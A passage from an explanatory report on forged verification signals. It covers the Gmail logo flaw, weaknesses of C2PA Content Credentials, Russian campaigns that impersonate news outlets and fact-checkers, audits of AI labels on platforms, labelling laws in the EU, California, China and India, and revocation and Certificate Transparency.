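The logo and its certificate belonged to UPS, but Gmail's check that UPS had sent the message was flawed. Gmail accepted SPF, a method in which a company publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Many companies share a large email provider's servers, so a message from a listed server may come from a different customer. Google at first closed Plummer's report, calling the result intended behaviour. After Plummer publicised the case, Google reopened it, blamed a vulnerability at a third party, and began to require DKIM,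 a stricter method in which the sender's domain signs each message.

Plummer's report showed that a scammer had attached a genuine mark to the wrong message, but not how often scammers did this. Google could repair the fault within days because it controls Gmail. No single company controls all the software that checks Content Credentials, so forged Nikon photographs kept passing some checks for months.

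### Differences between these marks and media credentials

Few genuine pictures carry Content Credentials so far, so even a small number of forged credentials can greatly reduce the odds that a picture carrying one is genuine. A forger who wants strangers to believe a picture also has more to gain from a credential than an established newspaper whose readers already trust it. Edelman found this pattern, and it probably applies to Content Credentials too, at least in part.

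Unlike a TRUSTe seal or a blue check mark, which looked the same whoever had it, a Content Credentials manifest names its signer. This is an important advantage because a reader can consider how often forgers manage to sign as the Eastmoor Courier, which is much rarer than forgers managing to sign under any name at all. The advantage disappears if the reader sees only the icon or has never heard of the company named.

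The malware figures are a poor guide to how many forgers will steal signing keys. Malware without a valid signature may trigger a warning or fail to run, while social media platforms display unsigned pictures like any others, so forgers have less reason than malware authors to steal a key today. That would change if platforms warned people about unsigned pictures or promoted signed ones, as BEUC's complaint about X's algorithm suggests. Rewarding honest photographers for adopting credentials also raises the price of a stolen key.

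The effects of a failure also last longer for pictures than for websites. When browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, its customers could install certificates from another authority. If C2PA removed the authority behind the Courier's cameras, the newspaper could sign its old photographs again, but the new signature would show only that the Courier vouches for them now, and could not replace the camera's record from the day it photographed the bridge.

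## Cases of impersonated newsrooms, fact-checkers and verification services

A propagandist can exploit a newsroom's reputation by copying its logo onto a video, without obtaining a certificate or a check mark. Russian influence campaigns published at least 906 fake reports under the names of 163 real news outlets between March 2023 and September 2026, according to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026), which cites a count by the monitoring company NewsGuard. They impersonated the broadcaster Euronews most often, 82 times. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports an 850% rise over the past year, though closer monitoring may account for some of it.

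One of the best-documented campaigns is Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka or, in Microsoft's naming, Storm-1679. The news agency AFP and the activist group Antibot4Navalny exposed part of it in January 2024. The Finnish company CheckFirst and the research organisation Reset Tech have since traced it back to at least August 2023 and found that it targets fact-checkers as well as the public.

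### How the fakes borrow credibility

*Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 150 of the campaign's videos and found that over 85% carried the logo of a Western news organisation. The makers took old footage from YouTube and stock libraries and added captions, background music and the logo. People who trust the BBC may trust a video that carries its logo. They watch it directly on Telegram or X, so there is no odd web address to make them suspicious.

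Ten videos impersonating the French outlets Le Figaro and RFI ended with credits listing people who work there. A viewer who looks up the names will find real journalists and may think they have verified the video, even though the names don't prove it is authentic.

Other videos impersonate experts. ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025), from a London-based institute that studies extremism and disinformation, examined 135 items the campaign posted on X in the first three months of 2025. In about 40% of the videos, the makers had added AI-generated speech to apparently real footage of academics, reporters or police officers. They cloned academics' voices roughly four times as often as those of people in any other field. Academics are a clever choice because a professor's title impresses people who don't know the professor's voice. Someone who searches for the footage may also find the genuine clip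 and wrongly conclude that the whole video is real.

The campaign also invents findings by professional investigators. Atanasova and colleagues found seven videos, most with the BBC's logo, that credited false stories to Bellingcat, a group known for investigations based on public sources. One quoted Bellingcat researchers and a former NATO secretary general in support of an invented story that a Ukrainian official had paid $27 million for a place on Time magazine's list of influential people. The video looks like a BBC report on something Bellingcat has checked, so it relies on the credibility of both.

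The operators can make several fakes that support one another, a technique that Atanasova and colleagues call "content amalgamation". They might edit anti-Ukrainian graffiti into a photograph of a Paris street and make a screenshot in which the newspaper Le Parisien seems to report on it. A forensic specialist found signs of manipulation in 42 of 53 such photographs, and the signs were moderate to strong in 32 of those 42. The other 11 may still be fake, because social media compression can erase the traces.

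The operators then used the graffiti to attack the people investigating it. A video with the logo of the French outlet 20 Minutes claimed that a fact-checking journalist at France 24 had paid an artist to paint the slogans so that the channel could blame Russia. Recorded Future's *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* (2024) lists AFP, Bellingcat and CheckFirst among the organisations the campaign has imitated, so the operators have imitated at least two of the organisations that exposed them.

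### Where the QR codes led

Some posts included a QR code, a square pattern that a phone's camera reads as a web address. The codes offered the reader a way to "verify" the video. In Atanasova, Lesplingart and Kuster's *Operation Overload Activity Update September 2024*, the researchers followed codes that carried the branding of VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online. The process worked as follows:

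1. An account posts the fake with a code that seems to come from a trusted institution.
2. The reader's phone opens a page full of advertisements on me-qr.com, a free service for making QR codes.
3. After the reader gets past the advertisements, the service forwards them to VIGINUM's real website.
4. The reader sees a genuine government address and may take it as confirmation, although the website does not endorse the video.

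Recorded Future found other codes, often marked "verified", that led to the homepages of the BBC and the CIA. A code labelled "BBC verified" accompanied a false report that the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik had endorsed Donald Trump. A fake FBI alert about biological attacks carried a code for the CIA's homepage.

A few codes led to the address 127.255.255.254. Recorded Future describes a seemingly harmless file hosted there, but internet standards reserve all addresses that begin with 127 for the user's own device, so a phone that followed such a code would have tried to connect to itself.

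The VeriSign logo on the fake bank page in the 2006 phishing experiment worked the same way. To check a video, a reader would need to find that video on the BBC's site, and the homepage doesn't help much.

The September update calls the reason for the VIGINUM link unclear, while Recorded Future is almost certain that the codes are there to add credibility. That explanation fits the word "verified" well. Services of this kind often let customers count scans, so the operators may also have wanted to know how many people tried to check. Neither report gives a scan count.

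The codes are also dynamic, which means each one contains only an address at me-qr.com, and the account holder can change where that address forwards people. A fact-checker could test a code and publicly report that it is harmless, and the operators could redirect it to malware the next day. Neither report describes them doing this.

The researchers also found that an individual connected to Otri, a Russian marketing agency, had probably created the codes as early as 2022. CheckFirst learned that someone had used a Russian home internet connection to log in to one of the campaign's email accounts in August 2024. This is good evidence that at least some of the operators work from Russia, but it does not establish who gives them orders.

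### Requests to investigate

The campaign is most unusual in sending its fakes to the people best able to expose them. According to Atanasova and colleagues, a fake usually appears first on Russian-language Telegram channels and then on pro-Kremlin websites. One X account posts it, and a second replies to newsrooms and fact-checkers with a link, asking them to check it. The campaign then sends emails from Gmail accounts in the names of supposedly concerned citizens, with subject lines such as "Please check".

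In February 2024, one of the campaign's accounts posted a fake film poster about Ukraine's president, supposedly from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. A few hours later, another account posted the first of 128 replies about it, which reached more than 140 organisations. Altogether, the campaign's accounts tagged over 800 organisations in more than 75 countries. Some were probably tagged unintentionally, because a reply on X also tags every account mentioned in the original post.

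An exchange with CORRECTIV, a German newsroom, suggests that one motive was to get fact-checkers to publicise the false stories. A journalist there answered one of the emails and explained what was wrong with the stories. The sender expressed respect for this assessment and asked whether the work could "be seen by as many people as possible". A published correction repeats the false claim to readers who might never have seen it, and it can make an obscure fake look important. The other likely motive was to waste fact-checkers' time. The emails arrived from Monday to Friday and paused for Western public holidays, so the senders seem to have followed newsrooms' working hours.

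The size of the email campaign is hard to establish. The June 2024 study collected 221 emails from 20 organisations. In the September update, CheckFirst estimated that the operators sent 71,000 emails between January and September 2024. It multiplied the number of emails it had received itself by the 245 addresses on a contact list that the operators used. The estimate, about 290 emails per address, assumes that everyone on the list received every message. This is reasonable because organisations mostly received identical emails.

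CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a summary of its 2025 report, says that after September 2024 researchers recorded over 700 emails and nearly 600 different fakes, which used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. The 700 includes only emails the researchers recorded, so the drop from 71,000 does not mean that the campaign shrank.

Counts also vary widely depending on who collects them. CheckFirst found nearly 600 fakes from one campaign in well under a year, whereas NewsGuard found 906 from three campaigns in three and a half years. NewsGuard counted only fake reports issued in the names of news outlets, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it.

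### Stolen identities and the 2026 elections

*Operation Overload* (2026), by Fecher, Warren and colleagues at Clemson University, describes how the campaign impersonated moderately well-known people, from political candidates to university staff, on Bluesky in January and February 2025. The social network was then attracting many people from X. Many of those impersonated had accounts on X but not yet on Bluesky, so Bluesky users had no genuine account to compare with the fake. The impostors promoted right-wing German politics before that year's federal election.

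On 18 August 2026, less than a month before Sweden's election, the campaign published at least six videos that attacked the governing parties, Ukraine, Ukrainian refugees and Germany, or tried to frighten voters. Nazari and Smirnova report in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* that the videos carried the names of the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter, Poland's TVP World, AFP, Germany's Spiegel, Euronews and Deutsche Welle. They suggest that the range of countries may have been meant to make it look as if independent newsrooms across Europe were confirming one another. Two days later, another false Euronews report called Russian election interference a myth invented by ruling parties.

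The operators also sent the Swedish videos to TjekDet, a Danish fact-checking organisation. Before regional elections in Germany, they made up allegations against little-known state politicians. These allegations could be more effective than stories about a president, since fewer journalists know enough about a state politician to recognise an invented scandal.

By mid-September the campaign had turned to the US midterm elections. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) describes 16 videos that combined real footage of American celebrities, altered sound and CNN's logo. In November the campaign targeted Spain, according to *Matryoshka disinformation campaign takes aim at Spain's election* (2026) by Euronews, whose name the campaign regularly uses.

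### Cloned websites and stolen bylines

Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that researchers exposed in 2022, imitates a newspaper's whole website. To imitate the Eastmoor Courier, an operator would register a similar web address, copy the newspaper's design and publish a false article among familiar headlines. The browser could even show a genuine padlock icon. Social media accounts would then link directly to the article, so few readers would see the real homepage.

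EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, found networks of Facebook pages and fake profiles that promoted the false articles. The operators abandoned most of these accounts after use. A single operator controlled the imitation web addresses, some of which came from a Russian registrar. EU DisinfoLab did not formally attribute the campaign to anyone. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), a later investigation for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, links it to Russian Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff.

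A cloned site can be more persuasive than a video with a logo because readers can explore it. It is also easier to expose and shut down, since its address differs from the real one and a registrar can cancel it. Operation Overload's videos have no fake address to spot or cancel, and anyone can download and repost them. Recorded Future sees a possible organisational link between the campaigns, partly because some of the same automated accounts promoted both, but it tracks them separately.

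Another Russian campaign, Storm-1516, builds websites that look like newspapers and publishes false stories under the names or photographs of journalists. Maldita.es' *‘I found out I’d been impersonated months later’* describes the case of Robert Schmidt, a German reporter whose name appeared on an invented investigation that accused a foundation led by Ukraine's first lady of child trafficking. Schmidt found out in March 2025, when an editor in eastern Europe wrote to him asking for more information about it. Later, a source for an article on Belarus hesitated to work with him because of the false story.

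Helen Brown, who writes about music and theatre for The Telegraph, found her photograph beside a false report about corruption in Ukraine, published under the name Charlotte Davies on a site called "The London Telegraph". A reader who searched for the photograph would have found a real journalist at a real newspaper with almost the same name as the site. Storm-1516 has also invented journalists. It hired an actor to play one on YouTube and, more than a year later, staged the character's murder as another story.

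### Rival fact-checking bodies

An organisation can also issue false verdicts under its own name. War on Fakes appeared on Telegram soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It uses the format of a fact-check, with a claim, a verdict and an explanation, to defend the Russian government's account of the war. The Global Fact-Checking Network, co-founded by the Russian state news agency TASS, followed in 2025 and has recruited members abroad. Maldita.es identifies one member as Sonja van den Ende, who has often shared Storm-1516's stories.

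If a fake fact-check carries AFP's logo, a reader can look on AFP's website or ask the agency, which will disown it. The Global Fact-Checking Network, by contrast, would confirm that a verdict was its own. Valid Content Credentials on its articles would confirm the same thing, but the reader would still have to judge whether its work was honest. A certificate authority that only confirms names does not help with that judgement, which lists of verified publishers are meant to inform.

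The network's name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network, an older body that assesses fact-checkers against a code of principles. A reader who half remembers the older name could easily confuse the two, even though the newer network has not copied anyone's logo.

### Fake detection tools and forged credentials

The published investigations of Operation Overload and Doppelganger do not appear to describe a fake AI-detection website, a doctored screenshot of a checking tool or an invented forensic report on a picture. Operation Overload does use fabricated letters, documents and research findings to support its stories. One fake USA Today video also cited pictures, supposedly from "Microsoft's neural network", of the United States after an election victory by Kamala Harris. The video used an AI company's authority to support a prediction, whereas a fake detector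 would use it to authenticate a recording.

Complete counterfeit fact-checks also seem to be rarer than Recorded Future's term "fake fact-checking content" might suggest. Much of this material consists of bogus requests for a fact-check and false stories credited to investigators. The "BBC verified" codes come close to impersonating BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team. Recorded Future lists the BBC among the imitated bodies, but not BBC Verify or PIB Fact Check, the Indian government's fact-checking unit. Fakes in their names may well have circulated in other campaigns.

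A forged detector result would be easy to make. Forensic tools often mark suspicious areas of a picture with patches of colour, and anyone can paint such patches onto a genuine photograph. The account in Iran that apparently doctored a protest video and then "exposed" it did so without a forged detector result.

No report on these campaigns seems to describe a forged Content Credential, a forged AI watermark or a misused signing certificate. The operators copied logos, names, voices and website designs. The simplest explanation is that they didn't need to do more, since few viewers expect a news clip to carry credentials. But forgeries may have gone unnoticed, because uploading a file can remove a forged credential before any researcher sees it, and studies of influence campaigns usually examine posts, not the hidden data in original files.

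### Audience and removals

The campaign seems to have a small audience for the amount of work involved. Of the 135 items ISD examined from early 2025, only one spread widely among real users. It claimed that the US aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine, and it gained more than 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account and other prominent users shared it. The other posts depended heavily on automated accounts for their likes and shares.

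ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) examined about 300 accounts from the following three months. The table compares the campaign's activity on X in the two periods.

| Posts on X | January to March 2025 | April to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated a media organisation | 50% | 70% |
| Imitated an individual | About 37% | 7% |
| In English | 69% | 96% |
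| Removed by X | 20% | 73% |

TikTok and Bluesky removed over 90% of the posts in the sample. The Bluesky posts averaged less than one like each. On TikTok, an account posing as a Euronews journalist got nearly 300,000 views. But some of the campaign's TikTok accounts had more likes than views, which suggests that many of the likes were artificial. ISD concluded that the campaign was failing to engage real users.

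The Swedish case shows that a high removal rate can hide slow removal. Individual posts had between 133,000 and 211,000 views, although Nazari and Smirnova think inauthentic accounts produced a substantial share of these. The researchers reported the videos to X on 22 August. X rejected the reports the next day but removed the videos on 24 August, six days after they first appeared. By then the campaign had moved on to the French presidential election. Nazari and Smirnova point out that Bluesky, a much smaller company, generally removes such material before many people see it.

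These studies can only measure fakes that researchers recognise. ISD identified the campaign's accounts partly by stolen logos, AI voices, QR codes and links to automated accounts. A fake without these features would probably not have entered the sample, and might have been more successful because it looked less like propaganda. ISD also left out Telegram, where many posts seem to be meant for Russian speakers.

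Researchers could estimate some of what they miss by comparing two independent collections. If one team finds n₁ fakes, another finds n₂, and k appear in both, the total is roughly n₁ × n₂ / k. With invented figures of 100, 80 and 40, the estimate is 200 fakes, of which the teams together found 140 and missed 60. The method assumes that the first team's chance of finding a fake does not depend on whether the second team found it. If both teams searched for the same logos and QR codes, this assumption would fail and the estimate would be too low.

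We also can't tell from view counts whether anyone changed their mind. Some of the 4.2 million views of the USAID video probably came from people who already believed the story, and others from people who thought it was ridiculous. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that repetition makes false stories seem truer, and this has support in psychology, but they did not survey anyone who had seen these videos. The damage to particular people is easier to document. Schmidt knows of one source who hesitated, but he doesn't know how many others never replied.

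### The cost to fact-checkers

Journalists can spend an afternoon on a fake that almost nobody has seen. Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news organisations about roughly 50 of the campaign's fakes, an average of five each. If, for illustration, each article took half a working day, the total would be 125 days of work, but nobody seems to have measured the actual time.

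Much of this work overlapped. The Australian organisation AAP FactCheck debunked a false story about Ukraine's first lady, and so did Full Fact, Reuters, Euronews and Logically Facts, according to AAP FactCheck's *Russian fake news content targeting Ukraine president's wife spreads online*. Publishing several articles on the same story may still be useful, because readers in different countries use different sources. But once one organisation has traced the footage, the others gain little by tracing it again.

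The emails now waste less of fact-checkers' time. In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, Jordi Ilić of the Croatian fact-checking site Faktograf recalls that the first few looked like real enquiries. Darvin Murić of Raskrinkavanje, in Montenegro, regretted the wasted minutes, although the emails did not disrupt the newsroom's overall work. Fact-checkers then warned one another and learned to recognise the repetitive wording and long lists of links. These accounts come from a few organisations in one region that already belonged to a network that shared warnings. A small local newspaper might take much longer to notice the pattern.

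ISD now recommends reporting on the campaign only when a fake attracts real attention, the tactics change, or a large dataset reveals something useful. This is sensible for most newsrooms, since a correction can give an obscure fake the publicity its makers want. It is harder to follow for an organisation whose own name is on the fake, because people who ask it whether the video is real need an answer.

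Fact-checkers who ignore suspicious emails also risk missing genuine questions from the public. These often come with a link and a request to check it, and the campaign has made such messages look like spam. If a resident of Eastmoor emailed a fact-checker about a fake picture of the ruined bridge, the fact-checker might delete the message unread.

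## Audits of platforms and the laws that require labels

Most people who doubt a picture look at what the platform displays beside it rather than contacting a fact-checker. Several large platforms have promised to show when AI made a picture or video. Journalists have tested those promises by uploading AI content and recording what happened to its marks.

### What platforms displayed

In October 2025 reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it carried OpenAI's Content Credentials. They posted it on eight platforms using the default settings. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to open.

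The test used a single video clip, and not all the platforms had promised to label AI videos. TikTok and LinkedIn had, but Meta and Pinterest had promised to label only images.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

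Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a repeat audit in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from the news industry standards body IPTC, explains many of the remaining gaps in labeling. OpenAI and Google record the use of AI in a C2PA manifest, while Meta records it in an ordinary metadata field that IPTC designed. Most platforms looked for only one of the two.

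| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA manifests, but not Meta's field |
| Pinterest | 67% | Meta's field and OpenAI's manifests, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's manifests, but not Meta's field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's field |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Meta's field in some images, but no C2PA manifests |

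LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three companies' marks, which probably explains why both scored about two thirds.

IPTC recommends that AI companies use both methods. This would get more AI content labelled, but the ordinary metadata field is unsigned, and anyone can add it to a genuine photograph with free software. Someone who wanted the Courier's bridge picture to look AI-generated could probably get Instagram to label it that way. Indicator uploaded only AI content, so its audits measured missing labels, not false ones.

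### What AI companies provided

Platforms also can't read a mark that the generator never added. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act* (2025). They found that 38% of the generators had adequate machine-readable marks and 18% had visible labels for deepfakes. The study took place more than a year before the EU's marking rules applied, so these figures are a baseline rather than a measure of compliance.

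By August 2026, AI companies in California and the EU also had to help the public detect their output. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports a survey, conducted with WITNESS, of 13 companies with enough users to fall under California's law. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. In 243 tests of the other companies' detectors, only one detector recognised all the images from its own company's generator. When a detector misses an image, a forger can post the genuine result showing that the company found no AI mark.

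### Why missing credentials help forgers

The more often genuine pictures lose their credentials, the less readers can infer from a missing credential. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 pictures are genuine and the other 100 are fakes without credentials. If 5% of the genuine pictures reach readers with their credentials intact, 855 arrive without them. A picture without credentials then has an 89.5% chance (855 in 955) of being genuine, barely below the 90% for all pictures.

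If 95% of genuine pictures kept their credentials, only 45 would arrive without them. The chance that a picture without credentials was genuine would fall to 45 in 145, or 31%, and a forger would have a strong reason to counterfeit credentials. At present, the forger of the Eastmoor picture can leave them out.

Readers also get little practice with real provenance labels. Someone who has seen provenance only as a line in a YouTube description has no real panel to compare with the invented one beside the fake bridge. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these audits followed signed camera photographs. YouTube does display some camera credentials, as Buchanan's forged video showed.

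### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It gives different duties to "providers", which supply AI systems, and "deployers", which use them professionally. The main duties for pictures, video and sound are:

- Providers must put machine-readable marks on their systems' output and make it detectable. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
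- Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Small companies face the lower of the two limits. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

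According to the guidelines, a platform that merely distributes other people's content is not a deployer, so Article 50 does not require it to display or preserve marks. The European Commission only encourages platforms to do so. The labelling duty also excludes people who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity, even if they post them on social media.

Minor edits need no machine-readable mark. The guidelines' examples include blurring faces, which is close to what Khanna did to his football photograph. Removing an object requires a mark if the removal changes the picture's meaning. An official who erased a traffic cone from the Courier's photograph would probably not trigger this duty, but the AI company might mark the picture anyway.

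The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply with the law, which applies whether or not they sign. It requires signatories to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on most images, audio and video. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part on marking and 219 the part on labelling, according to the European Commission (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the marking part, but Adobe, Midjourney and TikTok are not on its list of signatories.

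The code treats forgery mainly as an engineering problem. Signatories must test whether their marks resist copying, removal and alteration, and whether their tools can detect marks changed to misrepresent a file's origin. They must also protect their signing keys unless this is impossible, as in some AI systems that run on a user's own computer. These requirements could make forgery harder, but they don't apply to forgers.

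The most useful measure against counterfeit detector results is a less prominent requirement that a signatory's detector supply, on request, a digitally signed copy of its result. The copy must include the file's hash, the time, and an address or other identifier for the detector. A newsroom that receives an alleged result can check the signature and compare the hash with the file, but a reader who sees only a screenshot of the result cannot.

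The code could also leave the public with dozens of genuine detectors, which would make it hard to recognise a false one. Signatories therefore have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. One option is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that tells software which company's detector to use. Bontcheva and colleagues require safeguards against misuse of these systems. Without safeguards, a forger who could change the signpost might send software to a detector that finds nothing.

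Impersonation of a newsroom falls under Article 50 only if it involves a realistic AI imitation. The guidelines count cloned voices of a newspaper's podcast presenters as a deepfake. The definition covers "entities", but the European Commission takes this to mean animals and other living things, not organisations. Operation Overload's cloned professors would therefore need a label, but a video made without AI from stock footage and a stolen BBC logo would not. The law applies to foreign deployers who expect their content to circulate in the EU, but people running a covert campaign are unlikely to label their own fakes.

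### California, China and India

California's AI Transparency Act covers AI providers with more than a million monthly users. The state legislature postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Providers must offer a free detection tool, put a hidden mark in their images, video and audio, and let users add a visible one. The hidden mark identifies the provider and the AI system, and records when the system made or altered the content.

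The 2025 amendment, AB 853, also gave other companies duties that start later. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check for provenance data in widely adopted formats, tell users when reliable data are available and let them inspect the details. They must not knowingly strip the data where keeping them is technically feasible. The Washington Post's report put the start of this duty a year too early. From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer hidden provenance marks and turn them on by default, where feasible.

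These duties address the failures that the audits found, but they could also expose many more people to forged credentials unless platforms check signatures and revocation before they call the data reliable.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on content that could confuse the public, and information about its origin in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check the metadata and label content as AI-generated if they find a mark there, possibly AI-generated if the uploader declares it, or suspected of being AI-generated if they find other traces of AI. These three labels are more informative than a single one, but a forger can still add false metadata to a real picture.

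Of the four sets of rules, only China's expressly prohibit maliciously forging the required labels. They also forbid supplying tools for such forgery or harming others through improper labelling. The ban would cover a false AI label put on the Courier's photograph to damage the newspaper. It fits a counterfeit "Cr" icon less well, because that icon is not one of the required AI labels.

India's amended Information Technology Rules, in effect since 20 February 2026, require AI content to carry a prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata or another identifier of its origin. Services must not let users remove the label or the identifying data. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and take reasonable technical steps to verify the answer. AI services must also try to prevent users from making false documents or deceptive depictions of real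 people and events. That could cover an AI-generated letter falsely attributed to a newspaper, but not a copied website built by hand.

| Rules | Missing or removed marks | Forged marks | False labels | Impersonated verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law and code | Covered, but platforms have no duty under Article 50 | Signatories must test their resistance to forgery | Signatories must review reported errors | Only AI deepfakes, which need a label |
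| California | Covered, including removal by large platforms from 2027 | No specific ban | No specific ban | Not covered |
| China | Covered | Malicious forgery banned | Banned if improper labelling harms others | Not specifically covered |
| India | Covered | No specific ban | Large platforms must verify uploaders' declarations | Some AI-made false documents and deceptive depictions |

Other laws on fraud, trademarks and consumer protection may still apply to an impostor. For example, the EU fined X over its check mark under its law on online platforms.

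### One official icon

The EU code includes a free icon that organisations can use to label deepfakes: the letters "AI", with versions that add "generated" or "modified". The case for a common symbol is fairly strong, since platforms now display provenance in very different ways and people would have only one symbol to learn. The European Commission (2026) also expects it to simplify compliance and reduce costs. In user tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood the icon more easily when it included a word.

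But anyone can download the icon, and it has no signature and doesn't identify who applied it. Under the code, labels should preferably be embedded in the picture, where both genuine and false ones survive screenshots. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* also points out that using the icon doesn't prove that an organisation has complied with the law.

According to the European Commission (2026), the code's drafters planned to add an interactive layer later because research suggested that details about what AI had changed could help people trust the label. A pasted icon would not open this layer, but that would expose a forgery only if every genuine icon did, and the code still allows icons that do nothing when clicked. It also allows organisations to use their own designs, so people may have to learn several symbols.

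How much a forger gains by copying an icon depends on what the icon means. An "AI generated" icon would undermine the fake picture of the bridge, so its forger would leave it off. A forger would use the icon mainly to discredit the real photograph, and in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, false AI labels on real photographs had no significant effect on belief in the accompanying claims. The EU icon therefore seems worth the risk of copying. A free icon that meant "verified photograph" would be far more dangerous, because forgers would want to put it on their fakes.

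## Measures against counterfeit verifiers

A free icon looks the same whoever uses it, but software can check a signed credential before a reader sees it. For Content Credentials, this check depends on C2PA's official trust list, which replaced a temporary list that C2PA closed to new entries on 1 January 2026. Companies can keep signing with certificates from the old list until the certificates expire, and pictures signed that way remain valid under the older rules. A forger who holds one of these certificates could therefore keep using it until it expires, although C2PA encourages validators to distinguish old credentials from new ones.

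### Assurance levels

Before C2PA accepts a product that signs content, its maker must describe how the product creates and stores its keys and prevents misuse. C2PA then sets the product's maximum assurance level. Level 1 has flexible requirements and Level 2 requires stricter controls, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate authority SSL.com. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that an individual phone can receive a lower level than its model's maximum.

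A product's level indicates how confident people can be that it signs only what its maker intended. The Pixel 10, a Level 2 product, withstood a reporter's basic tricks, but the same kind of protection did not stop Buchanan, who took control of running Pixel phones. A forger can also choose the weakest product on the list, because readers will probably see the same "Cr" panel whichever product signed the file. Young and colleagues want checking tools to display low-security signatures in a way that discourages people from relying on them too much. A photo desk could go further and accept only files from Level 2 products when dealing with strangers, but that would turn away witnesses with cheaper phones.

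### Revocation checks that protect privacy

C2PA protects readers' privacy mainly by moving the revocation check to the moment of signing. The camera or editing program requests a signed statement from the certificate authority that its certificate has not been revoked, then attaches the statement and a time-stamp to the manifest. Anyone can later validate the picture without contacting the authority.

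If validators required this statement, a thief could not use a stolen key after the authority had revoked the certificate. But a thief who signs a picture before anybody notices the theft gets the same statement as the owner would. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, that picture remains valid even if the authority later revokes the certificate. If Horshack's Nikon had attached these statements, his forgeries might have remained valid after the revocation.

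Validators therefore also need to learn about later revocations. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes how Firefox does this for website certificates without revealing users' browsing to anyone, including Mozilla. The browser keeps a compressed record of all revocations on the user's device, and Mozilla says updating it takes about 300 kilobytes a day. Authorities issue tens of millions of website certificates every day, so this largely answers the objection that revocation lists are too long to download.

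Media certificates could become even more numerous. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for each signature, so that nobody can link two pictures to the same phone by their certificates (Paquin, 2026, *Privacy for C2PA signers*). Revoking a compromised phone could then mean revoking thousands of certificates. But C2PA's ban on downloaded lists of revoked certificates looks increasingly odd, because the web is abandoning the alternative that C2PA allows, which is to check a certificate's status online. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of website certificates, planned to stop supporting these online checks in May 2025, according to Ristić, who writes a newsletter on web security.

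Mandatory revocation checks would give attackers a new target. If a validator accepts pictures when it cannot get revocation data, a forger can block the data. If it rejects them, someone who wants to discredit a genuine picture can block it too. Storing the revocation list on the device reduces this problem, because an attacker would have to block updates for days rather than interrupt one query.

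### How Certificate Transparency works

Revocation helps only after someone has discovered a bad certificate. After the DigiNotar breach, engineers created Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that makes false website certificates easier to find. Certificate Transparency's own site describes the process:

1. A website's owner asks a certificate authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the owner controls the domain.
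2. The authority creates a "precertificate", which contains the same information as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
3. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each one immediately returns a signed time-stamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, usually within 24 hours.
4. The authority attaches these promises to the final certificate and gives it to the owner.
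5. When someone visits the website, Chrome or Safari looks for promises from at least two logs and rejects a certificate without them.
6. Monitoring services search the logs and alert owners to new certificates for their domains.

Each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree so that others can detect if its operator deletes an embarrassing one. Software hashes every certificate, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, which the operator signs. Any change to an old entry changes the final hash. To prove that a log of n certificates contains a particular one, the operator needs to supply only about log₂ n hashes, or 20 for a log of a million. Monitors can also check that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's.

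### What the logs have caught

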